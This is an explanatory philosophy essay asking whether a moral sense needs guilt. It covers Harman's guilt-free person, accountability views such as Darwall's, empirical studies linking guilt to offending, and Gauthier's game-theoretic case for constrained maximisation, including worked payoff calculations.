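# Can a moral sense emerge from rational agency without feelings of guilt? Evolutionary and game-theoretic accounts of morality

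## What are guilt, a moral sense and rational agency?

Many philosophers have treated guilt as part of what makes a person moral. Another tradition draws on game theory and evolutionary biology to explain moral rules as terms of cooperation that agents could keep because they benefit from doing so. If this explanation works, an agent that never felt guilty could perhaps have a morality, or at least a good part of one.

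The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who thought that morality does not need guilt, described the case of Mary, who believes that it is wrong to steal a book from the library. She steals one anyway and feels nothing afterwards. The case raises the question of what she lacks.

She does believe that taking the book was wrong. If a friend asked her, she would say so and mean it. To deny that she *really* believes it, on the grounds that a real moral belief would hurt, assumes the very thing in dispute. Clarke and Rawling argue in *Reason to Feel Guilty* that believing oneself blameworthy is not enough for feeling guilty, because guilt has a felt quality that the belief alone lacks. Guilt feels bad, and it commonly pushes people to apologise, make amends or resolve to do better.

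The gap is easy to miss because the English word "guilty" can describe either a feeling or a fact. *The Emotion of Guilt* (Meriste, 2025) describes a test that Andrew Ortony proposed in 1987, under which a state is a true emotion only if anyone who feels it is actually in it. Nobody feels sad without being sad, but people do feel guilty without being guilty, and Mary is guilty without feeling it. The guilt she lacks is a painful feeling of self-blame over something one has done, which is separate from her judgment that she did wrong.

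### Regret, shame and fear

If the book turns out to be dull, Mary might wish she had left it on the shelf and still feel no guilt. That wish is regret, which requires neither self-blame nor a moral fault. Morton (2017), in *Cousins of Regret*, gives the example of someone who regrets, in middle age, never having learned the saxophone, and a less innocent example of someone who regrets having told a rival the whole truth.

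Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing guilt from regret. *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret* compared choices that affected only the chooser with choices that affected somebody else. People felt much more guilt when a bad outcome fell on another person than when it fell on themselves, but their regret did not differ significantly. However, the analysis covered only 22 people, and the regret scores leaned the same way as the guilt scores, so the finding about guilt is much firmer than the finding about regret.

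Shame is harder to separate from guilt. The usual distinction is that a guilty person thinks "I did a bad thing" and an ashamed person thinks "I am bad". Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, object that people feel guilty about traits such as selfishness or laziness, and can feel ashamed of one defect without condemning themselves entirely. They add that a questionnaire used in many of the supporting studies has this distinction built into its items, so the results could be expected to fit it. On their own account, shame concerns falling short of the person one wants to be, and guilt concerns one's responsibility for harm. A man can therefore feel ashamed of his looks, but is unlikely to feel guilty about them unless he thinks he is responsible for them.

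Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*. Each of 42 volunteers played a game as one of four people estimating numbers of dots. The volunteers believed that a stranger received an electric shock if any of the four got it wrong. The experimenters varied the strength of the shock, and varied responsibility by changing how many of the other players had also got it wrong. Stronger shocks raised guilt about three times as steeply as shame (regression slopes of 0.74 and 0.23). Greater responsibility raised shame more than guilt (slopes of 0.93 and 0.57).

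The result on harm fits Miceli and Castelfranchi's account. The result on responsibility seems to count against it, since they treat responsibility as the distinguishing feature of guilt. But a player who bore full responsibility in this game was the only one who had misjudged the dots, which is embarrassing whether or not anybody gets hurt. The experiment therefore mixed being at fault with looking incompetent, which leaves the result on responsibility open to doubt.

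Of the emotions close to guilt, fear of punishment matters most for an agent who reasons strategically. Miceli and Castelfranchi point out that a son can dread his parents' punishment for failing their standards and feel no shame. Guilt and fear differ most clearly when nobody could ever find out about the wrongdoing. A library thief who feared only the librarian would be at ease if the alarm were broken and the building empty, whereas a guilty thief can suffer over a theft that nobody will ever discover. An agent who feels only this fear will follow the rules about as far as they are enforced.

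### Does guilt need the thought that one did wrong?

Unlike Mary, who thinks she has done wrong but doesn't feel guilty, Darin Strauss seems to have felt guilty without thinking he had done wrong. When he was eighteen, a classmate's bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car, and he hit and killed her. The police found that he was not at fault, and he didn't blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades. In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Zhao uses Strauss's case to argue against what he calls the received account, on which guilt contains the thought that one has done something morally wrong. He cites John Rawls and Martha Nussbaum, among others, for this account.

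Zhao also gives stranger examples of guilt. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, told a friend he thought he had caused the death by taking more than his share of nutrients in the womb. Another man felt guilty as soon as he learned that a firefighter had died in a fall while trying to reach him in his wrecked car.

A defender of the received account can say that these people feel something other than guilt, most obviously agent-regret, Bernard Williams's name for the special regret a person has about what his own action brought about, even when he is not to blame. Zhao answers that Elvis performed no action in the womb. Zhao adds that agent-regret hurts in the same way as guilt and prompts the same urge to make it up to the victim, so the distinction looks like one drawn to save the theory. Ordinary speech seems to support Zhao, since drivers in such accidents call what they feel guilt.

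The defender can also say that the person does have the thought of wrongdoing but disowns it. Someone who grew up keeping kosher and has since stopped may still feel a twinge over a pork sandwich, because part of him still sees it as wrong. Zhao replies that such stubborn impressions usually come from mental shortcuts that are mostly reliable, whereas "I caused it, so I am to blame" is mostly false. This reply is weaker, because Zhao himself allows in a footnote that an unreliable shortcut can be worth having where a miss would do serious harm, as when people flinch at garden hoses because some snakes kill. Taking on too much blame may likewise be a minor mistake compared with shrugging off a death one really was at fault for.

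Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, had already defended a middle position, that a person can feel real guilt without believing that he is guilty. In her view, he can have the thought that he is responsible for a wrong without assenting to it. Meriste goes further and sides with Zhao in accepting people's reports of guilt, warning that a theory can never be refuted if it keeps attributing to people hidden beliefs that they have done wrong. Meriste reports that the philosopher John Deigh disagrees because he wants feeling guilty to stay tied to being guilty, including what being guilty implies about punishment.

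Defining guilt as self-blame favours the received account and makes Strauss a borderline case. The dispute hardly affects Mary's case, because she thinks she did wrong and every side would count guilt as a fitting response. At least on Zhao's reading of Strauss, the belief that one did wrong and the feeling of guilt can each occur without the other, so evidence that someone has one is not by itself evidence that they have the other.

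### Four capacities

A moral sense includes four capacities: telling right from wrong, being motivated by the difference, taking responsibility for one's wrongs, and caring about others for their own sake. It therefore involves more than feeling guilty. In most people these capacities occur together, and everyday language uses a single word for all four.

Mary can tell right from wrong, but it is less clear whether the difference influences what she does. Her theft of a book doesn't settle this, because people who feel guilty afterwards also steal. We would need to know how often she wants a book and leaves it where it is. Taking responsibility for a wrong means admitting it, listening to the people it hurt and putting things right where possible. Guilt helps with this. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, volunteers who felt guiltier gave the victim more money, and guilt had a stronger effect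 than shame. But Mary could return the book and apologise because she thinks she owes it, without feeling guilty. It is unclear from the story whether she cares about the library's other readers.

Huckleberry Finn, whom Morton discusses, is nearly her opposite. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and, judging by the code he grew up with, concludes that he has done wrong. He also knows he would feel just as bad if he gave Jim up. He cares about Jim as he should, even though the view of right and wrong he professes is terrible.

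It is easy to credit an agent with the wrong capacity. Someone who correctly sorts acts into right and wrong on a questionnaire has shown that they can tell the two apart, but not yet that they are moved by the difference. If someone keeps a bargain only because it benefits them, they have not yet shown any of the four capacities.

### Rational agents and the games they play

Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's goals, whatever they are. Theorists usually model it by giving each possible outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, for each option it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

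None of this requires selfishness. Zhu and colleagues fitted a utility function to the compensation that their volunteers paid:

U = −|κ × H/W + η − D|

Here D is the number of tokens given to the victim, H is the severity of the shock, and W is the number of players who got the dots wrong. κ is how strongly the giver responds to a share of the harm, and η is a baseline he would give regardless. Utility is highest when D equals κ × H/W + η. A giver with a κ of 2 and an η of 1 maximises utility by giving 5 tokens for a level-4 shock that two players caused, and 9 if only one player caused it. The function has no term for the giver's own money. It fitted the choices better than seven rivals, but predicted only 31% of them, compared with 9% for guessing. It also has no term for feelings, so someone who felt nothing could maximise the same function and give the same number of tokens.

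Rational agents run into trouble when the outcome also depends on what others choose. Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post. Each can cooperate by sending the goods, or defect by sending an empty box. Each ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: getting the other's goods and keeping their own (3), swapping (2), keeping what they had (1), and sending their goods but getting nothing (0). In each cell, the first number is A's payoff.

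| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B sends the goods, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B sends an empty box, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, who faces the same payoffs. Both send empty boxes and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The payoffs are utilities, so they already include any concern A has for B. If A cared enough about B, the payoffs would be different and the two would be playing another game.

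A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who alone switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who alone switches to defecting gets 3 instead of 2.

If the payoff for cheating a cooperator falls from 3 to 1 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. A fine, a bad reputation or a bad conscience might lower the payoff in this way. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag together pays each hunter 2, hunting hare pays 1 whatever the other does, and hunting stag alone pays 0. The game has two stable outcomes, in which both hunt stag or both hunt hare. The hunters are no longer tempted to cheat a cooperator,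 but each needs confidence that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better bet only if the other hunter is more likely than not to do the same.

Biologists apply the same payoff tables to creatures that don't reason. They treat the payoffs as numbers of offspring and ask which strategies spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few users of any other strategy cannot displace it. When members of a population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once with each partner, defection is stable because a rare cooperator gets 0 from nearly every encounter while the defectors around it get 1. Cooperation is not stable, because a rare defector among cooperators gets 3 while they get 2.

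An explanation of this kind covers why a trait spread, but not what motivates the individual who has it. The functionalist theories that Zhu and colleagues set out to test hold that guilt exists because harming a valued partner can wreck cooperation and so harm oneself. That rationale is self-interested, yet the mathematical function that best described their volunteers' payments left out self-interest. The two are compatible, just as parental love presumably spread because loved children were more likely to survive, though hardly any parent has loved a child for that reason. Similarly, a proof that cooperation is stable in some population would not show whether its members cooperate out of affection, fear or calculation.

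## Must a moral person be able to feel guilt?

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, would have doubted that Mary thinks stealing the book was wrong. On his account, thinking an act wrong partly means being disposed to feel guilty for doing it and to disapprove of others who do it. This explains the difference between holding a rule and merely being able to recite it. A guest at a monastery may know all its rules and follow them out of courtesy without thinking it wrong to talk at dinner.

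Mary's theft alone does not refute Brandt, because a disposition to feel guilt can fail to show, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall. Mary may still feel guilty about her other wrongs. Someone who never felt guilty about anything would be a problem for Brandt. He would have to say that this person's convictions were not moral beliefs, however carefully the person followed them. Brandt therefore makes guilt necessary for telling right from wrong and, because the prospect of guilt also deters people, for being motivated by the difference.

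Allan Gibbard's view, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), sounds similar. An act is wrong, roughly, if it would make sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. The Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science (2010), announcing a talk by Harman and Corey Maley, combined the two views by describing a person's moral principles as those he "would feel (or would be warranted in feeling)" guilt or shame for violating. But feeling guilt is very different from being warranted in feeling it. Gibbard's claim concerns only telling right from wrong, and it doesn't require the person judging to feel anything. A climber with no fear of heights can see that a crumbling ledge warrants fear, and Mary can likewise think that her theft warrants guilt.

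Gibbard explains wrongness in terms of guilt, which is circular if guilt contains the thought that one has done wrong. To avoid this, he needs a way to identify guilt without mentioning wrongness, perhaps by how it feels and what it prompts people to do. If Zhao is right that Darin Strauss felt real guilt without thinking he had done wrong, that helps Gibbard considerably.

Patricia Greenspan argues that the prospect of guilt helps motivate people to do their duty when they would rather do something else. In her view, anticipating guilt is already uncomfortable, and a person can escape the discomfort by doing what she ought to do. This claim is mainly about being moved by the difference between right and wrong. In *Guilt and Virtue*, Greenspan (1994) adds a role for guilt after the act. People who have done something seriously wrong can never have a clean record, but guilt gives them a way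 to be virtuous, if imperfectly. She thinks that even perfect virtue would seem to require guilt in a moral dilemma, where any choice breaks some duty.

Bernard Williams also tied guilt to what he called "the morality system", a way of thinking about how to live that centres on obligations that bind people whatever they want, and on blame for those who break them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he called guilt, or remorse or self-reproach, the typical first-person reaction to one's own wrongs within this system. Someone who never had it would not be a full moral agent in the system's terms. But Williams thought that ethical life was much wider than the morality system and that people would be better off without the system, so his remark doesn't by itself show that guilt is essential to being good.

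### Guilt as a way of answering to others

The most developed case for requiring a capacity for guilt comes from P. F. Strawson and Stephen Darwall. Strawson drew attention to what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and guilt, through which people hold one another to demands. Darwall argues that the ideas of moral obligation and wrongness make no sense apart from these attitudes.

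In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, Dill and Darwall describe a disagreement about whether a woman is obliged to risk her life. An act utilitarian thinks she is, because doing so would produce more good than anything else she could do. A critic agrees that this would be morally best but denies that she is obliged to do it. Both mean the same thing by "obliged", so being obligatory can't just mean being what the moral reasons most favour. Dill and Darwall say the missing element is accountability: an act is wrong if anyone, including the agent, would be justified in blaming the agent for doing it without an excuse.

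Someone who blames a wrongdoer, rather than merely despising him, demands an answer. Dill and Darwall say that blame carries "an implicit RSVP". Someone who feels guilty replies by accepting that the demand was legitimate. Dill and Darwall hold that taking responsibility always requires believing that one did wrong, internalising the standard one broke, and feeling self-blame, which is distinct from the belief. It often also involves admitting the wrong to others, accepting a penalty or compensating the victim. On this view, Mary could return the book, pay a fine and apologise to the librarian, and still not have fully held herself accountable.

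None of these philosophers claims that guilt is necessary for caring about others for their own sake. Dill and Darwall distinguish compassion from conscience, because a person can want to help someone without considering whether helping is required. They cite an experiment in which Batson and colleagues separated the wish to help a particular person from the wish to treat people fairly. So if guilt is essential to a moral person, it is because of its role in judgment, motivation or accountability.

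### Harman's guilt-free person

Harman's answer, in *Guilt-Free Morality* (2009), relies on an imagined person called B. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. B could have moral beliefs and act on them as a moral person does, yet never feel guilty.
2. When B does wrong, he can admit it, wish he had acted otherwise, apologise, make amends and try to do better. None of this requires him to punish himself.
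3. There are people like B. Harman reports that he does not feel guilt, and that some of his colleagues say the same of themselves.
4. B is a moral person.
5. So a moral person need not be able to feel guilt.

Harman's point is about serious guilt, as *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* notes. In *Deontic Moral Experience*, Ingram (2018) follows Gabriele Taylor in saying that a guilty person sees himself as having violated an obligation and as stained by the violation. B agrees that he violated an obligation but does not see himself as stained by it.

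Suppose B promises to feed a neighbour's cat and forgets, and the cat falls ill. He tells the neighbour it was his fault, pays the vet and sets an alarm for next time. Hating himself for an evening would not help the cat. It might help the neighbour, who may want to see that B minds, but B already minds. He cares about the cat and his promise, and he wishes he had kept it.

The argument doesn't strictly need its third premise. One coherent description of a moral person who feels no guilt would refute the claim that guilt is essential to morality by definition, even if no such person had ever lived. The reports answer a more modest objection, that human psychology doesn't work that way and B is about as relevant to human beings as an angel.

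People who hear about B tend to think of psychopaths, whom clinicians describe as lacking guilt. Harman points out that it is a fallacy to infer from this that people who lack guilt are psychopaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a hundred is a psychopath, that no psychopath feels guilt, and that five per cent of everybody else doesn't feel it either. A town of 10,000 would then have 100 psychopaths and 495 other people who never feel guilt, so about five in six of the people without guilt would not be psychopaths. Nobody knows the real proportion. Psychopaths are also callous and deceitful, and those traits alone could explain much of what they do.

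### What B might still lack

A follower of Gibbard can accept everything Harman says about B and still hold that what B did to the cat was wrong because it warranted guilt, whether or not B felt any. This reply keeps Gibbard's account of wrongness but gives up the claim that a moral person must be able to feel guilt.

To restore that claim, one would have to say that B is at fault for not feeling what his act warrants. Whether he is depends on what "warrants" means. A good joke warrants laughter, in that laughing at it makes sense, but someone who doesn't laugh has done nothing wrong. A man who feels nothing at his daughter's funeral seems to be missing something more important, but we would probably worry that he didn't love her. The analogous worry about B is that he doesn't care about the people he wrongs. Harman describes B as behaving the way a moral person does, which leaves open that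 he cares about them. If we know that he does, it's much less obvious that his lack of guilt is a separate fault.

Another worry is where B gets the idea of warranted guilt. He might learn it from people who do feel guilty, as a colour-blind person learns to call tomatoes red. If everyone were like B, there would be nobody to learn it from. People could still have rules, complaints and apologies, but on Gibbard's account it's unclear whether they would have the concept of wrongness. This objection seems fair to me, but it shows at most that a society needs some people who feel guilt, while Harman's claim is about an individual.

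Accountability seems to require more than regret, since no librarian would accept Mary's regret over a dull book as an answer. But B has more than regret, since he believes that he did wrong and owes his neighbour something. Dill and Darwall divide an emotion into a thought, a motive and a feeling. In guilt, the thought is that one has done wrong without excuse, and the motive is to hold oneself accountable. B can have both, so he lacks only the feeling of guilt.

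The dispute between the utilitarian and the critic shows that a wrongdoer has to answer for what he did, but not that he has to suffer while answering. Dill and Darwall's argument therefore doesn't establish their claim that the feeling is required. The neighbour might suspect that an apology without pain is insincere, but then the pain matters to her as evidence, and she might find other evidence, such as how B behaves next summer. Some victims would want the wrongdoer to suffer even if they were certain that he was sincere. The real disagreement is about whether he owes them that, and people who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer will be less impressed by B.

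B could also have a conscience in the sense that matters most to Dill and Darwall. They distinguish wanting not to be blamed from wanting not to be blameworthy, and count only the second as conscience. They discuss experiments by Batson and colleagues, in which people divided a pleasant and a dull task between themselves and a stranger after hearing that a coin toss was the fairest method. About half tossed the coin, but 90 per cent of those who tossed it gave themselves the pleasant task. When the experimenters sat people in front of a mirror, the figure fell to 50 per cent, as expected from a fair coin.

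Dill and Darwall think that the people without a mirror had fooled themselves into believing they had been fair, and that the mirror made this self-deception harder. Perhaps those in front of the mirror foresaw feeling guilty. But someone who simply wanted to be fair would have done the same once the mirror drew his attention to his cheating. Dill and Darwall also argue that the existence of guilt shows that conscience exists, since guilt is the form conscience takes after a wrong. Even if that's right, it doesn't follow that someone without guilt has no conscience, since guilt may be only one of the ways conscience shows itself.

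Harman's reports about himself and his colleagues are weak evidence. A philosopher may call a feeling regret where someone else would call it guilt, or may count only intense feelings as guilt and overlook mild ones. He may also have led a blameless life, in which case he might have the disposition Brandt cares about but never have had reason to feel guilty. Still, it would be a mistake to insist that Harman must feel guilty deep down. Meriste's warning about theories that keep attributing hidden beliefs to people applies equally to hidden feelings.

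### Do people who feel guilt behave better?

B behaves well by stipulation, but real people without guilt might behave much worse. Harman says there is no evidence that guilt improves conduct. Psychologists have studied the matter at length, mostly by measuring guilt-proneness, or how readily a person feels guilty.

June Tangney and her colleagues did the best-known work on guilt and shame in offenders. In *Two Faces of Shame*, they assessed 476 jail inmates soon after they were jailed, interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. The more guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend in that first year. Shame-proneness did not predict reoffending overall. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame others, which predicted more crime, but shame without that tendency predicted less.

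The study's two strengths are that Tangney's team measured guilt before the new offences and didn't rely only on what the former inmates told them. Arrests alone would have missed many reoffenders. According to George Mason University's *Can the Circle Be Broken*, 40 per cent of those interviewed had been arrested within a year, but two-thirds had either been arrested or committed a crime that went undetected. Interviews alone would have been skewed by people who like to make a good impression, since they may claim both to feel guilty and to have stayed out of trouble.

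*The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (2016) pooled 25 studies and found that delinquency had a correlation of −0.278 with guilt and −0.130 with shame. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation, and −1 a perfect inverse one. In a group where half the members are guilt-prone and half offend, a correlation of −0.278 would mean that about 36 per cent of the guilt-prone members offend, compared with 64 per cent of the others. That is a substantial difference, though many guilt-prone members would still offend and many of the others would obey the law.

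The link with kindness looks weaker. Tignor and Colvin (2017), in *The Interpersonal Adaptiveness of Dispositional Guilt and Shame*, found an average correlation of 0.13 between guilt-proneness and a prosocial orientation. Malti and Krettenauer (2013), in *The relation of moral emotion attributions to prosocial and antisocial behavior*, combined 42 studies with 8,009 participants. Such studies typically tell a child about someone who does wrong and ask how the wrongdoer would feel. The answers were related to prosocial behaviour (d = 0.26, a correlation of about 0.13) and somewhat more to antisocial behaviour (d = 0.39, a correlation of about 0.19). But a child who says that a thief would feel bad is predicting a feeling, and B could make the same prediction about other people.

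### What the questionnaires measure

Much of this research uses the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA), which describes everyday mishaps and asks people how likely they would be to react in various ways. One mishap is forgetting a lunch with a friend, and thinking that one should make it up to the friend soon counts as guilt. B would rate that reaction as very likely.

Giner-Sorolla, Piazza and Espinosa (2011), in *What do the TOSCA guilt and shame scales really measure*, tested whether the guilt score is closely related to feeling guilty. In their first experiment, students rated a candidate for a teaching job who was Black, Muslim or lesbian, and then received a fake score indicating that they were prejudiced. A control group skipped this part. The students then reported their feelings. Afterward, in another room, a different experimenter asked them to divide £200,000 among charities,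 some of which served these groups, and to fill in questionnaires about their racial and other attitudes.

Among students who had learned of their supposed prejudice against Black or Muslim people, those with higher TOSCA guilt scores gave more money to the relevant charities and expressed less prejudice, but did not report feeling guiltier. Those with higher TOSCA shame scores reported more guilt and self-criticism but did not give more. In a second experiment with 78 students, guilt scores again predicted making amends but did not predict feeling guilty.

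If this is right, some of the best evidence for the value of guilt is evidence for the value of wanting to put things right, which Harman said a moral person could do without guilt. Tignor and Colvin's results also suggest this. They found that guilt was more strongly linked to prosocial orientation when it was measured with scenarios, as in the TOSCA, than with checklists of feelings.

The experiments could easily have missed a modest link with feelings, because only about 40 students in each were in the relevant group and the guilt scale was not very reliable. In the first experiment, the researchers also regrouped the students after seeing that those who had rated the lesbian candidate did not feel bad about it. In both experiments, they statistically removed from the guilt score whatever it shared with the shame score, which may have removed the bad feeling they were looking for. This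 concern is serious for the first experiment, where the two scores were correlated at 0.56, but less so for the second, where the correlation was 0.25.

### Cause and correlation

Even a perfect measure of guilt would not settle whether guilt makes people behave better. Warm and consistent parents may raise children who feel guilty and who also stay out of trouble for other reasons. Repeated offending may also reduce guilt. Walters (2022), in *Conscience and delinquency*, partly addresses this by pooling studies that measured guilt, empathy or moral reasoning in young people and then delinquency months or years later. He groups the three together as conscience, and found that it predicted later delinquency. But measuring conscience first doesn't rule out a common cause or earlier offending.

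Some of the traits that accompany guilt could also explain moral behavior. Heynen et al. (2023), in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*, report from earlier meta-analyses that reoffending is more strongly related to moral cognition, which includes moral judgment and understanding what others feel, than to guilt, shame or sharing others' feelings. This is roughly what one would expect if B's way of being moral were workable.

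Experiments can give better evidence about whether guilt changes behavior. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 results and found that making people feel guilty made them more likely to comply with a request, with an effect of 0.26, or 0.35 after corrections for measurement problems. Compliance is not the same as good conduct, since the request may come from a swindler. Dill and Darwall emphasize a 1972 experiment by Regan, Williams and Sparling, in which shoppers who thought they had broken a stranger's camera became more likely to help a different person. That looks more like better conduct, and researchers have since found that guilt can make people more generous in economic games.

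Harman's statement is therefore too strong, and it was already too strong in 2009. There is evidence that guilt improves some conduct, but evidence that the *feeling* causes the improvement is much harder to find. The shoppers who felt guilty about the camera also believed that they had broken it, and that belief alone might have been enough to make a decent person more helpful. To separate the two, a study would have to compare people who are equally convinced that they did wrong, and equally committed to the standard they broke, but who differ in how bad they feel.

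Anticipated guilt presents the same difficulty. *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct* describes a study by Curtis and colleagues in which students who expected to feel guilt and shame had weaker intentions to pay someone else to do their coursework. This fits Greenspan's view that the prospect of guilt keeps people to their duties. But students who think cheating is seriously wrong will presumably both expect to feel guilty and intend not to cheat, and their intentions may not predict what they do when a deadline is close.

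Shame is another painful feeling that can go with repair. Dill and Darwall contrast it with guilt, saying that shame leads people to hide and to blame others. *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation* found that the contrast depends on the situation. When people could repair a failure, shame and guilt had almost the same positive link with constructive responses (0.44 and 0.43, in standard deviations). When repair was harder, the link disappeared for shame (−0.08) and remained for guilt (0.27). So guilt may matter most when little can be repaired, which is also when someone like B, having apologised and paid what he could, would have the least left to do.

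## Can self-interest give reason to keep moral rules?

Harman's B keeps his promises because he cares about the people he made them to. Someone who cared about nobody else would need another reason, most obviously self-interest. But keeping a promise doesn't always benefit the person who made it, and someone who keeps a rule only when it benefits him hardly treats it as a moral rule. The philosopher Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to solve this problem by arguing that a person does better for herself by becoming someone who keeps fair bargains even when breaking them would benefit her.

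### From indifference to a fair bargain

Gauthier begins with instrumentally rational agents who take no interest in how anyone else fares. If even these agents have reason to accept moral constraints, everyone does, whereas an argument that relied on sympathy would fail for anyone who had none. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) quotes a passage in which Gauthier declines to assume any emotional reluctance to cheat, because that assumption would make the view he opposes too easy to refute.

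Self-interested agents can often manage without morality. When someone buys bread, buyer and baker both get what they want by pursuing their own interests. Morality becomes useful when pursuing self-interest leaves everyone worse off. If two strangers, Ann and Ben, agree to swap goods by post and each sends an empty box, they get 1 each when they could have had 2 by keeping the agreement. Gauthier thinks of moral rules as the terms people like Ann and Ben would agree to in order to get the higher payoff.

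They would have to agree on how to share the gain. Suppose that by renting a machine together Ann and Ben can have it for ten hours a week, that each hour is worth £6 to Ann and £3 to Ben, and that without a deal neither gets anything. The most Ann could hope for is £60, and the most Ben could hope for is £30. Gauthier measures what each of them gives up as a fraction of the gain they could have hoped for:

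relative concession = (best hope − actual share) / (best hope − payoff without a deal)

If they split the hours equally, Ann gets £30 and Ben gets £15, so each concedes half of their possible gain. If they split the money equally, at £20 each, Ann concedes two-thirds and Ben only one-third. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the division in which the largest concession is as small as possible, which here means equal hours. The principle doesn't require comparing Ann's happiness with Ben's, because each concession is a fraction of that person's own possible gain.

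Rational bargainers might not settle on this principle. John Nash proposed that they maximise the product of their gains. For Ann and Ben this also gives equal hours. But suppose Ben has work for only four hours a week. Gauthier's principle then gives Ann about 7.1 hours and Ben about 2.9, with each conceding 29 per cent, while Nash's gives Ben all four. Ben will prefer Nash's solution, and it's hard to identify a mistake in his reasoning.

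The terms also depend on where the bargaining starts. If Ben has spent the past year robbing Ann, she will accept a poor deal to make him stop. Gauthier excludes this with his Lockean proviso, which forbids worsening other people's position except to avoid worsening one's own. He thinks people have no reason to keep an agreement that rests on earlier force or fraud. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) asks why the stronger party would give up such an advantage before bargaining begins, and concludes that Gauthier assumes some morality at the start instead of deriving it. That looks right, at least for a robber who expects to keep robbing successfully. People with nothing to offer are in an even worse position than Ann.

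### Hobbes's Foole

Suppose Ann and Ben do reach fair terms. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, imagined a "Foole" who agrees that making contracts is useful but asks why he shouldn't break one when that would benefit him more. Hobbes relied mainly on a sovereign who would punish him. Gauthier wanted to give the Foole a reason to keep his contracts even without a sovereign.

He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves her goals best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps fair, mutually beneficial terms with others disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would serve her goals better. If she expects the other person to cheat, she looks after herself. Suppose Ann is a constrained maximiser and Ben's parcel has already arrived. She still posts hers, even if she will never deal with him again and nobody will ever hear about it, so she isn't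 doing it to protect her reputation.

A straightforward maximiser will say that, whatever other people do, she does better if she is free to cheat. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes how Gauthier weighs this argument against a rival one, for agents who can see each other's dispositions perfectly, and favours constraint. The argument for being free to cheat treats other people's behaviour as fixed. But if Ben can see Ann's disposition, he will send her his goods if she is a constrained maximiser and an empty box if she is a straightforward one. Ann therefore never gets the chance to exploit him, so she gets 2 if she is constrained and 1 if she is not.

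### How well people must read each other

Real people can't see each other's dispositions perfectly. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of Gauthier's argument assumed that they could. Gauthier responded by assuming only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but sometimes get them wrong. Whether constraint is in a person's interest then depends on how often others misjudge dispositions.

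To work this out, divide the payoffs of the postal swap by 3, so that cheating a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating with a cheat is worth 0. Let u″ be the payoff when both cooperate and u′ the payoff when both defect, which are 2/3 and 1/3 here. Three further quantities matter:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
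- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her.

In every other meeting, both people defect and get u′.

A constrained maximiser can therefore count on u′, with two adjustments. With probability r she meets someone of her own kind, and with probability p they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. With probability 1 − r she meets a straightforward maximiser, and with probability q he exploits her, which costs her u′. On average she gets:

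u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser does better than u′ only when he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her. On average he gets:

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint pays when the constrained maximiser's average is higher. Subtracting u′ from both, moving the cost of exploitation to the other side and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

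The left side measures how well people judge each other's dispositions. On the right, the first fraction compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The rest reflects the risk of meeting cheats, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With the payoffs of the postal swap, the right side simplifies to 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
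|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/5 | 6 |
| 1/20 | 21 |

Suppose that constrained maximisers recognise each other in 60 per cent of their meetings and are exploited in 10 per cent of their meetings with cheats, so that p/q is 6. Use the original points of the postal swap, where mutual defection is worth 1. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers earn an average of 1.25 and cheats earn 1.10. If a fifth is constrained, both earn 1.04. If one in twenty is constrained, constrained maximisers earn about 0.94 and cheats earn 1.01.

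The threshold is always above 1, because cheating a cooperator gains more than cooperating with one. People who could only guess at each other's dispositions would trust a cheat at least as often as they managed to cooperate, so p/q would be no higher than 1 and constraint would never benefit them.

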